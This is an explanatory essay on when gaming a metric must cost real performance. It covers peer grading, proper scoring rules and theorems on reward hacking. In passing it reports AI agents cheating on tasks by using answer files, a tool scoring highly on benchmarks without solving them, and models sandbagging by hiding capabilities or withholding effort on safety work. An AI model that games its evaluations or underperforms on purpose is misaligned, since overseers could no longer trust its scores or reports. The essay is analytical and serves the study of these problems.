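# When Gaming a Metric Necessarily Destroys Task Performance

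## What does it mean for gaming a metric to cost performance?

Gaming a metric means changing one's behaviour to raise a score without doing the underlying task any better. For example, pupils learn tricks for a particular test format, and restaurants pay for favourable reviews. Economists know the problem through Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a goal. AI researchers mostly call it reward hacking. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, defines that term as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended work, and current AI agents do this often. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents assignments with an easy opportunity to cheat, such as a file that held the answer. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

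Metrics differ in how much someone loses by gaming them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that an auditing tool got near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving a single task, so gaming those benchmarks carried almost no penalty. Economists and computer scientists have designed scoring schemes under which a manipulator provably loses something. The loss may be in points or in the real quality of the work, and a proof that manipulation loses points does not necessarily show that it lowers quality.

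### A student with a pile of essays

Suppose the students in a university course grade one another's essays. This is the running example in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016). A student with a pile of essays can read each one carefully, skim for length and grammar, or give everyone top marks. In January 2024, about 500 students in a data-science course reviewed each other's charts, and 15% of them gave everyone full marks, as their instructor reports in *The psychology of peer reviews*. Another 4% gave everyone the same mark of around 80%, which the instructor considers the safer strategy.

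The metric here is the number of points the student earns for grading. Quality is the accuracy of the student's marks, not the merit of the essays. The signal is what the student privately observes or works out about an essay, and the report is the mark the student hands in. Gao and colleagues distinguish a signal that takes effort and carries information about an essay's merit from one, such as length, that every grader notices at a glance and that may be worthless as a guide to merit.

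A strategy specifies whether to do the reading and what to report for each impression, or signal, that the reading might leave. Reports may involve chance, so *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) writes the reporting part of a strategy as a matrix that gives the probability of each report for each signal. The honest strategy is to read carefully and report what one found. Manipulation here means any departure from the honest strategy, whether or not it brings any benefit.

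The expected score of a strategy is the average it would earn over all the essays and random outcomes that might come up. Most of the theorems concern only this average, which limits their scope. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that even if honesty earns the best average score under a rule, it may not be the best choice for someone who also dislikes risk.

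### Three claims about manipulation

Discussions of gaming tend to conflate three distinct claims. The mildest, *no gain*, is that no manipulation raises the expected score above what an honest strategy would get. *Strict cost* is the claim that every manipulation lowers the expected score. *Tracking* is the claim that any change of strategy that raises the score also raises the quality of the work.

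Some invented numbers show the difference. Half the essays are good and half are weak, and the only marks are "good" and "weak". A careful reader marks 90% of essays correctly, a student who goes by length 60%, and a student who gives top marks to everyone is right about the 50% that deserve them. The teacher, whose own marks are always right, can award points for grading in four ways:

- a flat fee of one point per essay, whatever the mark;
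- a fair check, with a point whenever the student agrees with the teacher on an essay drawn at random;
- a lopsided check, the same except that seven in ten of the essays checked are good ones;
- a match with a skimmer, with a point for agreeing with a second student who goes by length.

| | Quality (share of marks that are right) | Flat fee | Fair check | Lopsided check | Match with a skimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
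| Read carefully | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Skim for length | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Top marks for all | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Does *no gain* hold? | | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Does *strict cost* hold? | | no | yes | yes | no |
| Does *tracking* hold? | | trivially | yes | no | no |

If a careful reader and a skimmer make independent errors, the chance that they are both right or both wrong is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, as shown in the last column.

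Under the flat fee, nobody gains or loses by manipulating. Kong's definition of a truthful scheme therefore excludes the flat fee, because honest reporting must earn strictly more than uninformative reporting when at least one suitable peer is honest. Tracking holds for the flat fee only because no change of strategy raises the score.

Under the lopsided check, careful reading earns the highest score and every departure from it lowers the score, so a theorem about honesty being optimal would apply. Yet a student who has already decided not to read carefully can raise their score from 0.60 to 0.70 by giving everyone top marks instead of skimming, while their accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.50. No gain and strict cost compare each strategy only with the honest one, whereas tracking compares any two strategies. This matters for an agent who never reaches the honest strategy, either because they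 lack the ability or because it takes too much effort.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines a formal condition similar to tracking for systems trained on a reward. A proxy reward (the one used in training) is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, the one the designers care about. This condition is a little weaker than tracking because it allows the score to rise while quality stays the same.

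A scheme can also break the no-gain condition harmlessly. Suppose a student marks work out of a hundred, knows that their first impressions run five marks too harsh, and adds five to every mark they report. The student departs from the signal and scores better on a fair check, but the marks also become more accurate.

Kong proves something close to tracking for one peer-grading scheme. With at least three informative graders who do not communicate, and enough similar essays, the difference between two graders' expected scores is proportional to the difference in their quality. The result depends on Kong's measure of quality, which is a statistical relation between a grader's marks and the true ones. A grader who swapped "good" and "weak" on every essay would have the same quality by this measure, because anyone who knew of the swap could undo it, even though the swapped marks would mislead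 the students who received them.

### Points lost and quality lost

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, make the strong claim about AI-written reports, that an agent who distorts a report lowers both its score and the quality of the output. The score is the report's mutual information with other reports, or how much knowing one tells you about another. Their formal condition for resistance to gaming is weaker. It requires only that honest reporting score at least as high as any distortion, so a distortion could tie with honesty rather than lower the score. The condition also does not include output quality, so the link to quality needs separate evidence. They look for it in experiments that compare their scores with established quality metrics in tasks, such as translation, where a reference exists.

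Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, test the two kinds of resistance separately. A metric's score should fall when they remove or corrupt a text's content, and should not rise when they embellish the text without adding content. TVD-MI, the metric that Robertson and Koyejo favour, has a language model judge whether two reports concern the same source. Its score did not rise significantly in any of the 30 embellishment tests. But it failed to drop significantly in 15 of the 37 degradation tests, and on one set of peer-grading reviews it did not detect the deletion of every other sentence. A writer scored by this metric would therefore gain little by padding, but could often put in less effort without losing much score.

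Proofs about honest reporting also differ in whether they allow ties. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls a scheme proper if honesty earns at least as much as any other strategy when the other agent is honest, and strictly proper if it earns more. The paper also defines a compromise, informed truthfulness, under which no combination of strategies earns more than honesty by everyone, and any combination in which someone skips the work earns strictly less. Other strategies can still tie with honesty if every agent does the work. That seems a sensible place to allow ties, because the usual worry in practice is that a grader won't read the essay.

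Gaming can also leave quality unchanged. In the model of *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), improvement and cheating raise the measured feature by the same amount, but cheating takes less effort and only improvement changes the agent's true qualification. A student who cheats in such a model knows as much afterwards as before, but misses out on what they could have learned in the same hours.

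*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows that a teacher can sometimes use this trade-off without observing how a student spends their time. The student can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of study adds 2 to each. If only one score counted, dishonesty would earn more than study. But if the teacher adds the two scores, an hour of study earns 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3, so study is the better choice. If study added only 1 to each score, no weighting of the two could make it the best choice. Cheating still raises the grade compared with doing nothing, and the student loses points by cheating only because studying would have earned more.

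### Whether others have to be honest

Under the fair check, the student's score depends on the student's own marks and the teacher's. Careful reading is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the rest of the class does.

When a student is matched with another student instead, the best plan depends on the partner. If the partner reads carefully, careful reading earns 0.82, skimming 0.58 and blanket top marks 0.50. If the partner skims, skimming earns 1.00. Two careful readers are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Two skimmers are also in equilibrium, and they earn more. Gao and colleagues stress that schemes which only compare reports with one another always have such uninformative equilibria. Researchers call a scheme "incentive compatible" whether honesty is always the best strategy or is best provided that others are honest too, so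 the reader of a theorem has to check which guarantee it offers.

*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) notes that even if a scheme makes truth-telling the dominant strategy for people who already have a signal, it may give them too little reason to make the effort to get one.

### Why a cost is not prevention

A careful reader earns 0.30 points more per essay than a skimmer under the fair check, but a student who values the reading time at 0.40 points will still skim. Shnayder and colleagues observe that an evaluator can address this by scaling up the rewards if they know the most points a student would plausibly give up to avoid the effort.

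Motives from outside the scheme are harder to deal with, and the theory usually assumes that agents have none. Shnayder and colleagues state that their agents care about reports only because reports affect their payment, which excludes someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. It also excludes a student who wants to help a friend or push down a rival in the class ranking.

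*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) analyzes how much experts' outside interests can distort a decision based on their reports. A city asks experts how likely a severe storm is before it decides what to spend on flood barriers. One expert has ties to a construction company and gains from a high estimate, while another owns property that the barriers would devalue and gains from a low one. The city will later see whether the storm came and can base the experts' pay on the outcome. Even so, if the decision responds to the experts' beliefs at all, no finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision. In the worst case, the distortion is at least (γ/β) × sensitivity, where γ is the bound on the experts' combined outside interests, β is the budget for payments, and sensitivity measures how strongly the decision responds to beliefs.

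For example, suppose the penalty grows with the square of the lie, so that an expert who shifts the stated probability by *d* loses 10*d*² in expected payment and gains *d* from the construction company. The best shift is 0.05, where the expert loses 0.025 and gains 0.05. Doubling the penalty halves the best shift to 0.025, but no finite penalty brings it to zero, because the expert always gains more than they lose from a small enough lie. Bribes from a rational third party are easier to stop. Wüthrich and colleagues show that, for a suitable class of decisions, a large enough budget makes bribery cost more than it is worth to the briber.

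An AI system may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and a score penalty does not deter a system that wants to look incapable. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous capability to avoid restrictions on its deployment from one that holds back effort on safety work such as security review. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) constructs a theoretical setting in which a perfectly rational agent chooses to underperform.

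### What an evaluator has to work with

An evaluator can discourage manipulation in three ways. If the truth comes out later, as it does for a weather forecast, the evaluator can score the report against the outcome with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating its true belief. If the truth never comes out, the evaluator can compare reports with one another, as in peer prediction, but then something has to keep the other reporters honest. A trusted party can also redo a random share of the work as a spot check, provided that such a party exists and can judge the work.

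Some schemes combine these approaches. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) describes a peer-prediction scheme in which honest grading gives every student a higher reward than any other equilibrium. If a small fraction of the graders are teaching assistants who always grade honestly, honest grading becomes the only equilibrium.

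## Can an imperfect metric be impossible to game?

Every practical metric leaves something out. Skalse and colleagues found that an imperfect metric can still be unhackable, but only under narrow conditions. They studied reinforcement learning, where a system learns by adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward.

Their definition compares policies. A policy is the reinforcement-learning term for a strategy, and it gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected total under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

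J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If the set contains no such reversal, the functions are unhackable. Ties do not count as reversals, so a reward that is the same for every policy, such as a flat fee, is unhackable with respect to any other reward. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward trivial, and they call two functions equivalent if they rank all the policies identically. An evaluator would like an unhackable metric that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

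### Mixed strategies

In one of their examples, a household robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, its reward never ranks one cleaning plan above another that the owner values more, so the owner can safely leave out the kitchen. Leaving out the bedroom as well makes the reward hackable, because the robot then earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

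The safe version only works if the robot must follow a definite plan. If it can instead toss a coin each day, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails, it earns an average of 0.5 a day, while a robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0. But the owner gets one clean room a day from the kitchen robot and an average of only half a room from the coin-tossing one.

The same problem arises with a single decision and three options. Suppose a student grading a pile of essays can read an essay in full, read only its first page, or enter a random mark. The true values of these options are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their scores on the metric are 1, 0.6 and 0. If the student must use one option for the whole pile, the options rank in the same order on both measures. But the student could also read 55% of the essays in full and enter random marks for the rest, which yields 0.55 on both measures. Switching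 from that mix to reading only the first page of every essay raises the metric to 0.6 and lowers the true value to 0.5.

The metric scores B 0.1 too high, so any mixture of A and C with between 50% and 60% of A has a higher true value than B but a lower score. Reducing the error to 0.001 would narrow this range to between 50% and 50.1%, but would not eliminate it. The student can also start from any other policy that uses both A and C, and move a little probability from each to B, in the ratio 55 to 45. Each percentage point moved raises the expected metric by 0.0005 and lowers the expected true value by the same amount.

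Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every sufficiently small change to that policy's probabilities. If two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable on such a set, they must be equivalent on it. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, but nothing about how the environment works.

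This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its visit counts, which are how often the agent can expect to take each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The weights are the rewards, so each reward function has one fixed direction of steepest improvement in the space of visit counts. If two functions have different directions, some small step increases expected reward under one and decreases it under the other, and an open set always has room for that step.

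Considering only good policies does not prevent gaming, because the set of all policies within a small margin of the best one contains an open set. The set of nearly deterministic policies does too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the result to an agent that has the right reward but plans with a wrong model of how its environment responds. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two models of the environment also rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless the models are equivalent or one is trivial.

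### A finite list of options

An imperfect metric can be unhackable if the agent has to choose from a finite list of policies, as when the student must treat the whole pile in one way. If the rewards for A, B and C start at their true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reward for B is gradually lowered, the ranking stays the same until B ties with C at 0. B falls below C only when its reward becomes negative. A metric that awards 1 for A and nothing for B or C is therefore unhackable without being equivalent to the true value. It does not distinguish B from C, but it never ranks a worse option above a better one. Skalse and colleagues use the same idea to prove that every reward function has an unhackable, non-trivial and non-equivalent partner on a finite set of policies.

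Their original theorem required only that the set contain two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this condition by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one straight line. If they do, every non-trivial reward function ranks the policies in order along the line, so any two such functions give either the same ranking or opposite rankings. The visit counts of any two policies lie on a line, so an imperfect but unhackable metric needs at least three policies.

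The theorem guarantees that some unhackable metric exists, but not that the metric an evaluator already has is unhackable. A finite list also poorly describes how most AI systems learn. A language model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and training shifts those probabilities by small amounts. The negative theorem depends on such small shifts being possible.

### How serious is a reversal?

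Hackability means that a harmful change of policy exists, not that an agent will make it or that it would do much harm. In the grading example, reading everything in full has both the highest score and the highest true value, so strict cost holds even though tracking fails, as with the lopsided check. The metric's error is also never more than 0.1, so a change that raises the score can't lower the true value by more than 0.1.

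Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. It treats a policy change that lowers the metric but improves the true outcome the same as one that does the opposite, so a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes but solve climate change. They suggest ignoring disagreements below a certain size.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies this idea to errors in an agent's world model. It counts a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than ε under both models. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities. Then no reversal exists if the planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter, is shorter than √(ε/δ). This guarantee weakens as the horizon grows. With δ = 0.001, a horizon of 10 steps rules out reversals larger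 than 0.1, out of a possible total reward of 10, while a horizon of 100 steps rules out only those larger than 10, out of a possible 100.

### Staying close to known behaviour

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines the second option for methods with a single setting that controls how hard they optimize a proxy reward. Under general conditions, as that setting increases, the true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once. If it rises and then falls, the paper calls the peak the hacking threshold.

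*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calculates an example in which a system draws several candidate answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. There are five possible answers, and the proxy gives its highest scores to two rare and poor ones. The expected true reward is 0.31 with one candidate, peaks at 0.68 with eight, and then falls towards 0.10 as the number of candidates grows. The proxy score rises throughout, so an evaluator who sees only the proxy cannot tell when to stop adding candidates. With a different proxy that overrates the most common answer, true reward falls from the start.

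Another approach is to limit how far a policy may move from one the designer already knows. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true goal in ordinary behaviour. In normal traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But in a traffic simulator, autonomous cars that maximize average speed block the on-ramps, so the highway flows freely while cars on the ramps never get anywhere.

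Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r* > 0 across the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. In the traffic case, the reference policy imitates human driving. They define reward hacking as ending up with less true reward than the reference policy. Avoiding it is a weaker requirement than unhackability, because it compares the final policy with a single baseline and allows reversals along the way. They prove that

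true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)).

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the relevant reward under that policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy departs from the reference. It is one less than the average ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference, where the average is over actions drawn from the new policy.

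For example, suppose *r* = 0.8. If a new policy gains one standard deviation on the proxy with a divergence of 1, its true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If it gains 1.2 standard deviations with a divergence of 4, the guaranteed gain is zero. The theorem does not ensure that a policy with a positive guarantee exists. Applying it also requires an estimate of *r*, which depends on the true reward the designer cannot observe directly.

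The bound holds only if the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does. In the grading example, suppose the reference policy is a student who reads 55% of the essays in full and guesses the rest. The metric and the true value agree exactly on A and C, so their correlation is perfect. But switching to B, which this student never used, lowers the true value.

The kind of departure the designer limits also matters. Developers of language models usually penalize changes in the probabilities of the model's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize changes in the situations that the policy brings about, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time left glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Their penalty improved the true reward by about a third over the reference policy,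 while the usual penalties gave no improvement. The two kinds of penalty can differ greatly for an agent that takes many steps, though they coincide for a chatbot's single reply.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. If *g* is the proxy gain, the true gain is at least *r* × *g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²). In the first example above, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. However, the two bounds reach zero at the same point, so the new one guarantees larger gains but doesn't certify any additional policies. It also needs the same condition about new behaviour, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be where the reference policy never goes.

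Another approach is to repair the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the proxy and collect preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. They use these preferences to correct the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high, and repeat the process. Once the policy stops changing between rounds, it provably does at least as well as the reference policy, and the repaired proxy is unhackable relative to those two policies. The proof assumes that the preferences are error-free and based on how far each course of action falls short of the best one.

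In experiments with noisy simulated preferences, the method beat the reference policy in all four test environments. But in the diabetes simulation, much longer training on the repaired proxy made the results worse. The theorem does not rule this out because it covers only two policies.

A policy's distance from a reference policy limits how much damage gaming the proxy can do, but is not a measure of that damage. Wahi gives a bound in terms of KL divergence, another measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the proxy's errors lie in a range of width *M* and the divergence is *d*, the average error can change by at most *M* × √(*d*/2). With *M* = 1 and *d* = 0.02, the limit is 0.1. Wahi also constructs a case in which a policy that moves a short distance towards the proxy's one error exploits it more than a policy that moves much further in another direction.

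### Failures that nobody sampled

All of these methods need evidence about the true reward, and an evaluator can collect only a limited amount. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how humans and AI systems could agree on a set of objectives when they learn one another's beliefs by sampling. Nayebi constructs a case in which the disagreement is so rare that the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of possible task states, and concludes that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in large task spaces.

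The construction doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it is a worst case and concerns how hard it is to reach agreement. An untested state gives a system an opportunity to hack, but the system still has to find it. Random testing can still miss rare failures, however. If a system fails on one task in 10,000, 10,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing the failure, and 30,000 have a 5% chance. If the failure earns a high score, further training can make it far more common than it was during testing.

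*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reaches a related result from an economic model of an employee with several duties, only some of which the employer measures. If quality has many dimensions, and both evaluation and the agent's resources are limited, an optimized agent puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation does not cover. The paper argues that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because the number of possible interactions between tools grows faster than an evaluator can add checks. For example, ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The paper also derives an index that predicts the size of the distortion in each dimension before deployment.

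Nayebi's advice is to give up on uniform coverage and concentrate testing on the situations where a failure would do the most harm.

### What a guarantee has to restrict

A guarantee against gaming therefore has to restrict the agent's strategies or information, or the evaluator's goal. Penalizing departures from a reference policy restricts strategies. Scores based on mutual information do too, because their guarantees cover only post-processing, in which an agent distorts what it has already observed. Peer prediction relies on an assumption about other agents' strategies, usually that they report honestly.

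Spot checks and hidden tests keep an agent from knowing which pieces of work the evaluator will examine, so it cannot save its effort for those pieces.

Proper scoring rules apply only when the goal is an honest probability for an event whose outcome the evaluator will learn. They do not guarantee that the better-scoring of two dishonest forecasts does less harm. Proof checking tests only whether a proof establishes a formal statement. Nayebi notes that debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, relies on the judge being correct and unbiased. Its guarantees therefore cover only questions on which the judge can verify the disputed step.

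## What does a false probability cost when outcomes can be checked?

A scoring rule awards points for a probability forecast after the evaluator learns what happened. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. One natural rule, the linear score, awards the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 70% gets 0.7 points if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't. The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. But a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

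A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, which is the no-gain condition applied to misreported beliefs. It is strictly proper if every dishonest report has a lower expected score than the honest one, which is the strict-cost condition.

The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The logarithmic score, which dates back at least to Good in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In 1956, McCarthy characterized all proper rules for a finite set of outcomes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005 report; 2007 journal article) simplified his result and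 extended it to forecasts of almost any kind. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes how researchers in the 1970s applied such rules to meteorology, economics and psychology, and how Savage used them as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

### A curve and its tangents

Write *p* for the probability that the forecaster believes and *q* for the one they report. Let G(*p*) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief *p*. Apart from technical conditions, a scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph always bends upwards, and the rule pays

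- G(*q*) + (1 − *q*)G′(*q*) if the event happens;
- G(*q*) − *q*G′(*q*) if it does not.

Here G′ is the slope of the curve. The forecaster expects the first payment with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*, and the weighted sum simplifies to G(*q*) + G′(*q*)(*p* − *q*). This is the height, at *p*, of the straight line that touches the curve at *q*. An honest forecaster gets the height of the curve itself, so the expected cost of misreporting is the gap between the two:

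G(*p*) − G(*q*) − G′(*q*)(*p* − *q*).

The cost is never negative because a convex curve never lies below its tangents. If the curve is strictly convex, it meets each tangent at only one point, so the cost is zero only if *q* = *p*.

For the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, G(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), and reporting *q* while believing *p* lowers the expected score by (*p* − *q*)². For the logarithmic score, G(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), and the expected score falls by the KL divergence between the belief and the report, *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

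Suppose the forecaster who believes 0.7 reports 0.9. The honest report has an expected Brier loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The false report has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is 0.04 higher. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles these figures.) Under the logarithmic score, the false report raises the expected loss by about 0.15 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

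The table compares these two rules with the linear score and the zero-one score, which gives one point if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens. A negative cost means that the lie scores better than an honest report.

| Report, when the belief is 0.7 | Linear | Zero-one | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
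| 0.9 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.09 | infinite |

The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. It penalizes a forecaster for choosing the wrong side of 50%, but it gives every report above 50% the same score, so exaggeration carries no penalty.

The two strictly proper rules differ most near certainty. Reporting 52% instead of 50% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0004, and so does reporting 3% instead of 1%. The first misreport worsens the expected logarithmic score by 0.0008 and the second by 0.0092, more than ten times as much.

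All of these losses are averages. A forecaster who reports 0.9 instead of 0.7 gets a better Brier score whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time, but loses on average because the score is much worse on dry days. Over ten independent events of this kind, the exaggerator has a 38% chance of doing at least as well as an honest forecaster, and over a hundred events the chance is below 2%. An evaluator with only a few outcomes may therefore reward the exaggerator.

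The score also does not distinguish lies from honest mistakes. If it rains on 70% of the days in question, a forecaster who reports 90% loses the same 0.04 on average whether they believe that number or are lying.

### What the cost means for decisions

The penalty for a false probability can be interpreted in terms of the losses of people who use the forecast. Suppose there are many such people, and each takes a precaution if the probability exceeds a personal threshold *c*, the cost of the precaution as a fraction of the damage it would prevent. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a theorem that Schervish proved in 1989, showing that a proper scoring rule in effect adds up the losses from these decisions, with some weight on each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1.

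A report of 0.9 instead of 0.7 misleads only the people with thresholds between those two numbers. A person with threshold *c* in that range takes a precaution that isn't worthwhile and loses *c* − 0.7 on average, in units of the damage. Adding up these losses over thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 gives 0.02, and the Brier score doubles this, which gives the 0.04.

An evaluator who makes only one decision may care about a single threshold. Suppose a city will put up flood barriers if the chance of a flood exceeds 0.8, and the forecaster believes it is 0.7. Reporting 0.81 raises the forecaster's expected Brier penalty by only 0.012 but leads the city to the wrong decision. Reporting 0.5 raises the penalty by 0.04 and does no harm. The tracking condition therefore fails for the city, because the lie with the smaller penalty does more harm.

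### What ignorance costs

An honest forecaster who knows little also loses points. Under the Brier score, the expected loss from honestly reporting *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50%. Suppose a forecaster at 50% can study the weather charts and expects to end up at either 10% or 90%, with equal chances. The expected loss is then 0.09 in both cases, so studying reduces it by 0.16. Under the logarithmic score, studying reduces the expected loss from 0.69 to 0.33 nats.

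Under a strictly proper rule, any information that might change the forecaster's belief has a positive expected value. This follows from the same convex curve. Beliefs after study must average out to the belief before it, and the average height of a convex curve at two points is greater than its height at their midpoint.

A forecaster who hasn't done the work might try to look informed by picking 10% or 90% at random. Their expected loss is then 0.41, which is 0.16 higher than if they had admitted ignorance by reporting 50%. Someone who did the work but hides the result by reporting 50% also raises their expected loss by 0.16.

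A proper score stays proper when multiplied by a positive number *k*, so an evaluator can raise the reward for study to 0.16*k* by scaling the score this way.

### Small lies are nearly free

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for a false probability grows with the square of its distance from the forecaster's actual belief, as in the storm example. A forecaster who gains from the report itself therefore always comes out ahead if the lie is small enough.

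Suppose the evaluator pays *k* times the Brier score (with its sign reversed), and the forecaster gains *b* from outside for each unit of reported probability. The part of the expected total that depends on the report is *bq* − *k*(*q* − *p*)². Its slope is *b* − 2*k*(*q* − *p*), which is zero at

*q* = *p* + *b*/(2*k*).

If this value falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the best report is whichever end is closer. The storm expert with ties to a construction company had *k* = 10 and *b* = 1, so the shift was 0.05. At the best report, the forecaster gains *b*²/(2*k*) from the outside incentive and loses half of that in score.

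To keep the distortion below a chosen size *ε*, the evaluator needs *k* to exceed *b*/(2*ε*). If *b* = 1, keeping it below one percentage point requires *k* to be above 50, and keeping it below a tenth of a point requires *k* to be above 500. If *b* is at least 2*k*, the forecaster does best by reporting 1 whatever they believe, so the forecast carries no information. An evaluator who knows *b* can subtract *b*/(2*k*) from any report below 1, but forecasters' outside interests are usually private.

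The choice of scoring rule also matters. Under the logarithmic score, the best report differs from the belief by (*b*/*k*) × *q*(1 − *q*), which shrinks towards zero for very unlikely or very likely events. Suppose a forecaster believes that a disaster has a 1% chance and has an outside incentive to play it down, worth 0.1*k* for each unit by which the report falls. The best report is zero under the Brier score but about 0.9% under the logarithmic score, because reporting zero would risk an infinite loss. The first-order problem remains, however, since no smooth scoring rule penalizes the smallest lies heavily.

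### Right-or-wrong grading

Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", and do not ask for a probability. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer.

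They argue that this helps explain why models continue to hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, after training meant to stop it. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. Right-or-wrong grading puts the second model ahead by 64 to 60, although it can reliably answer no more questions than the first and has made 36 false statements.

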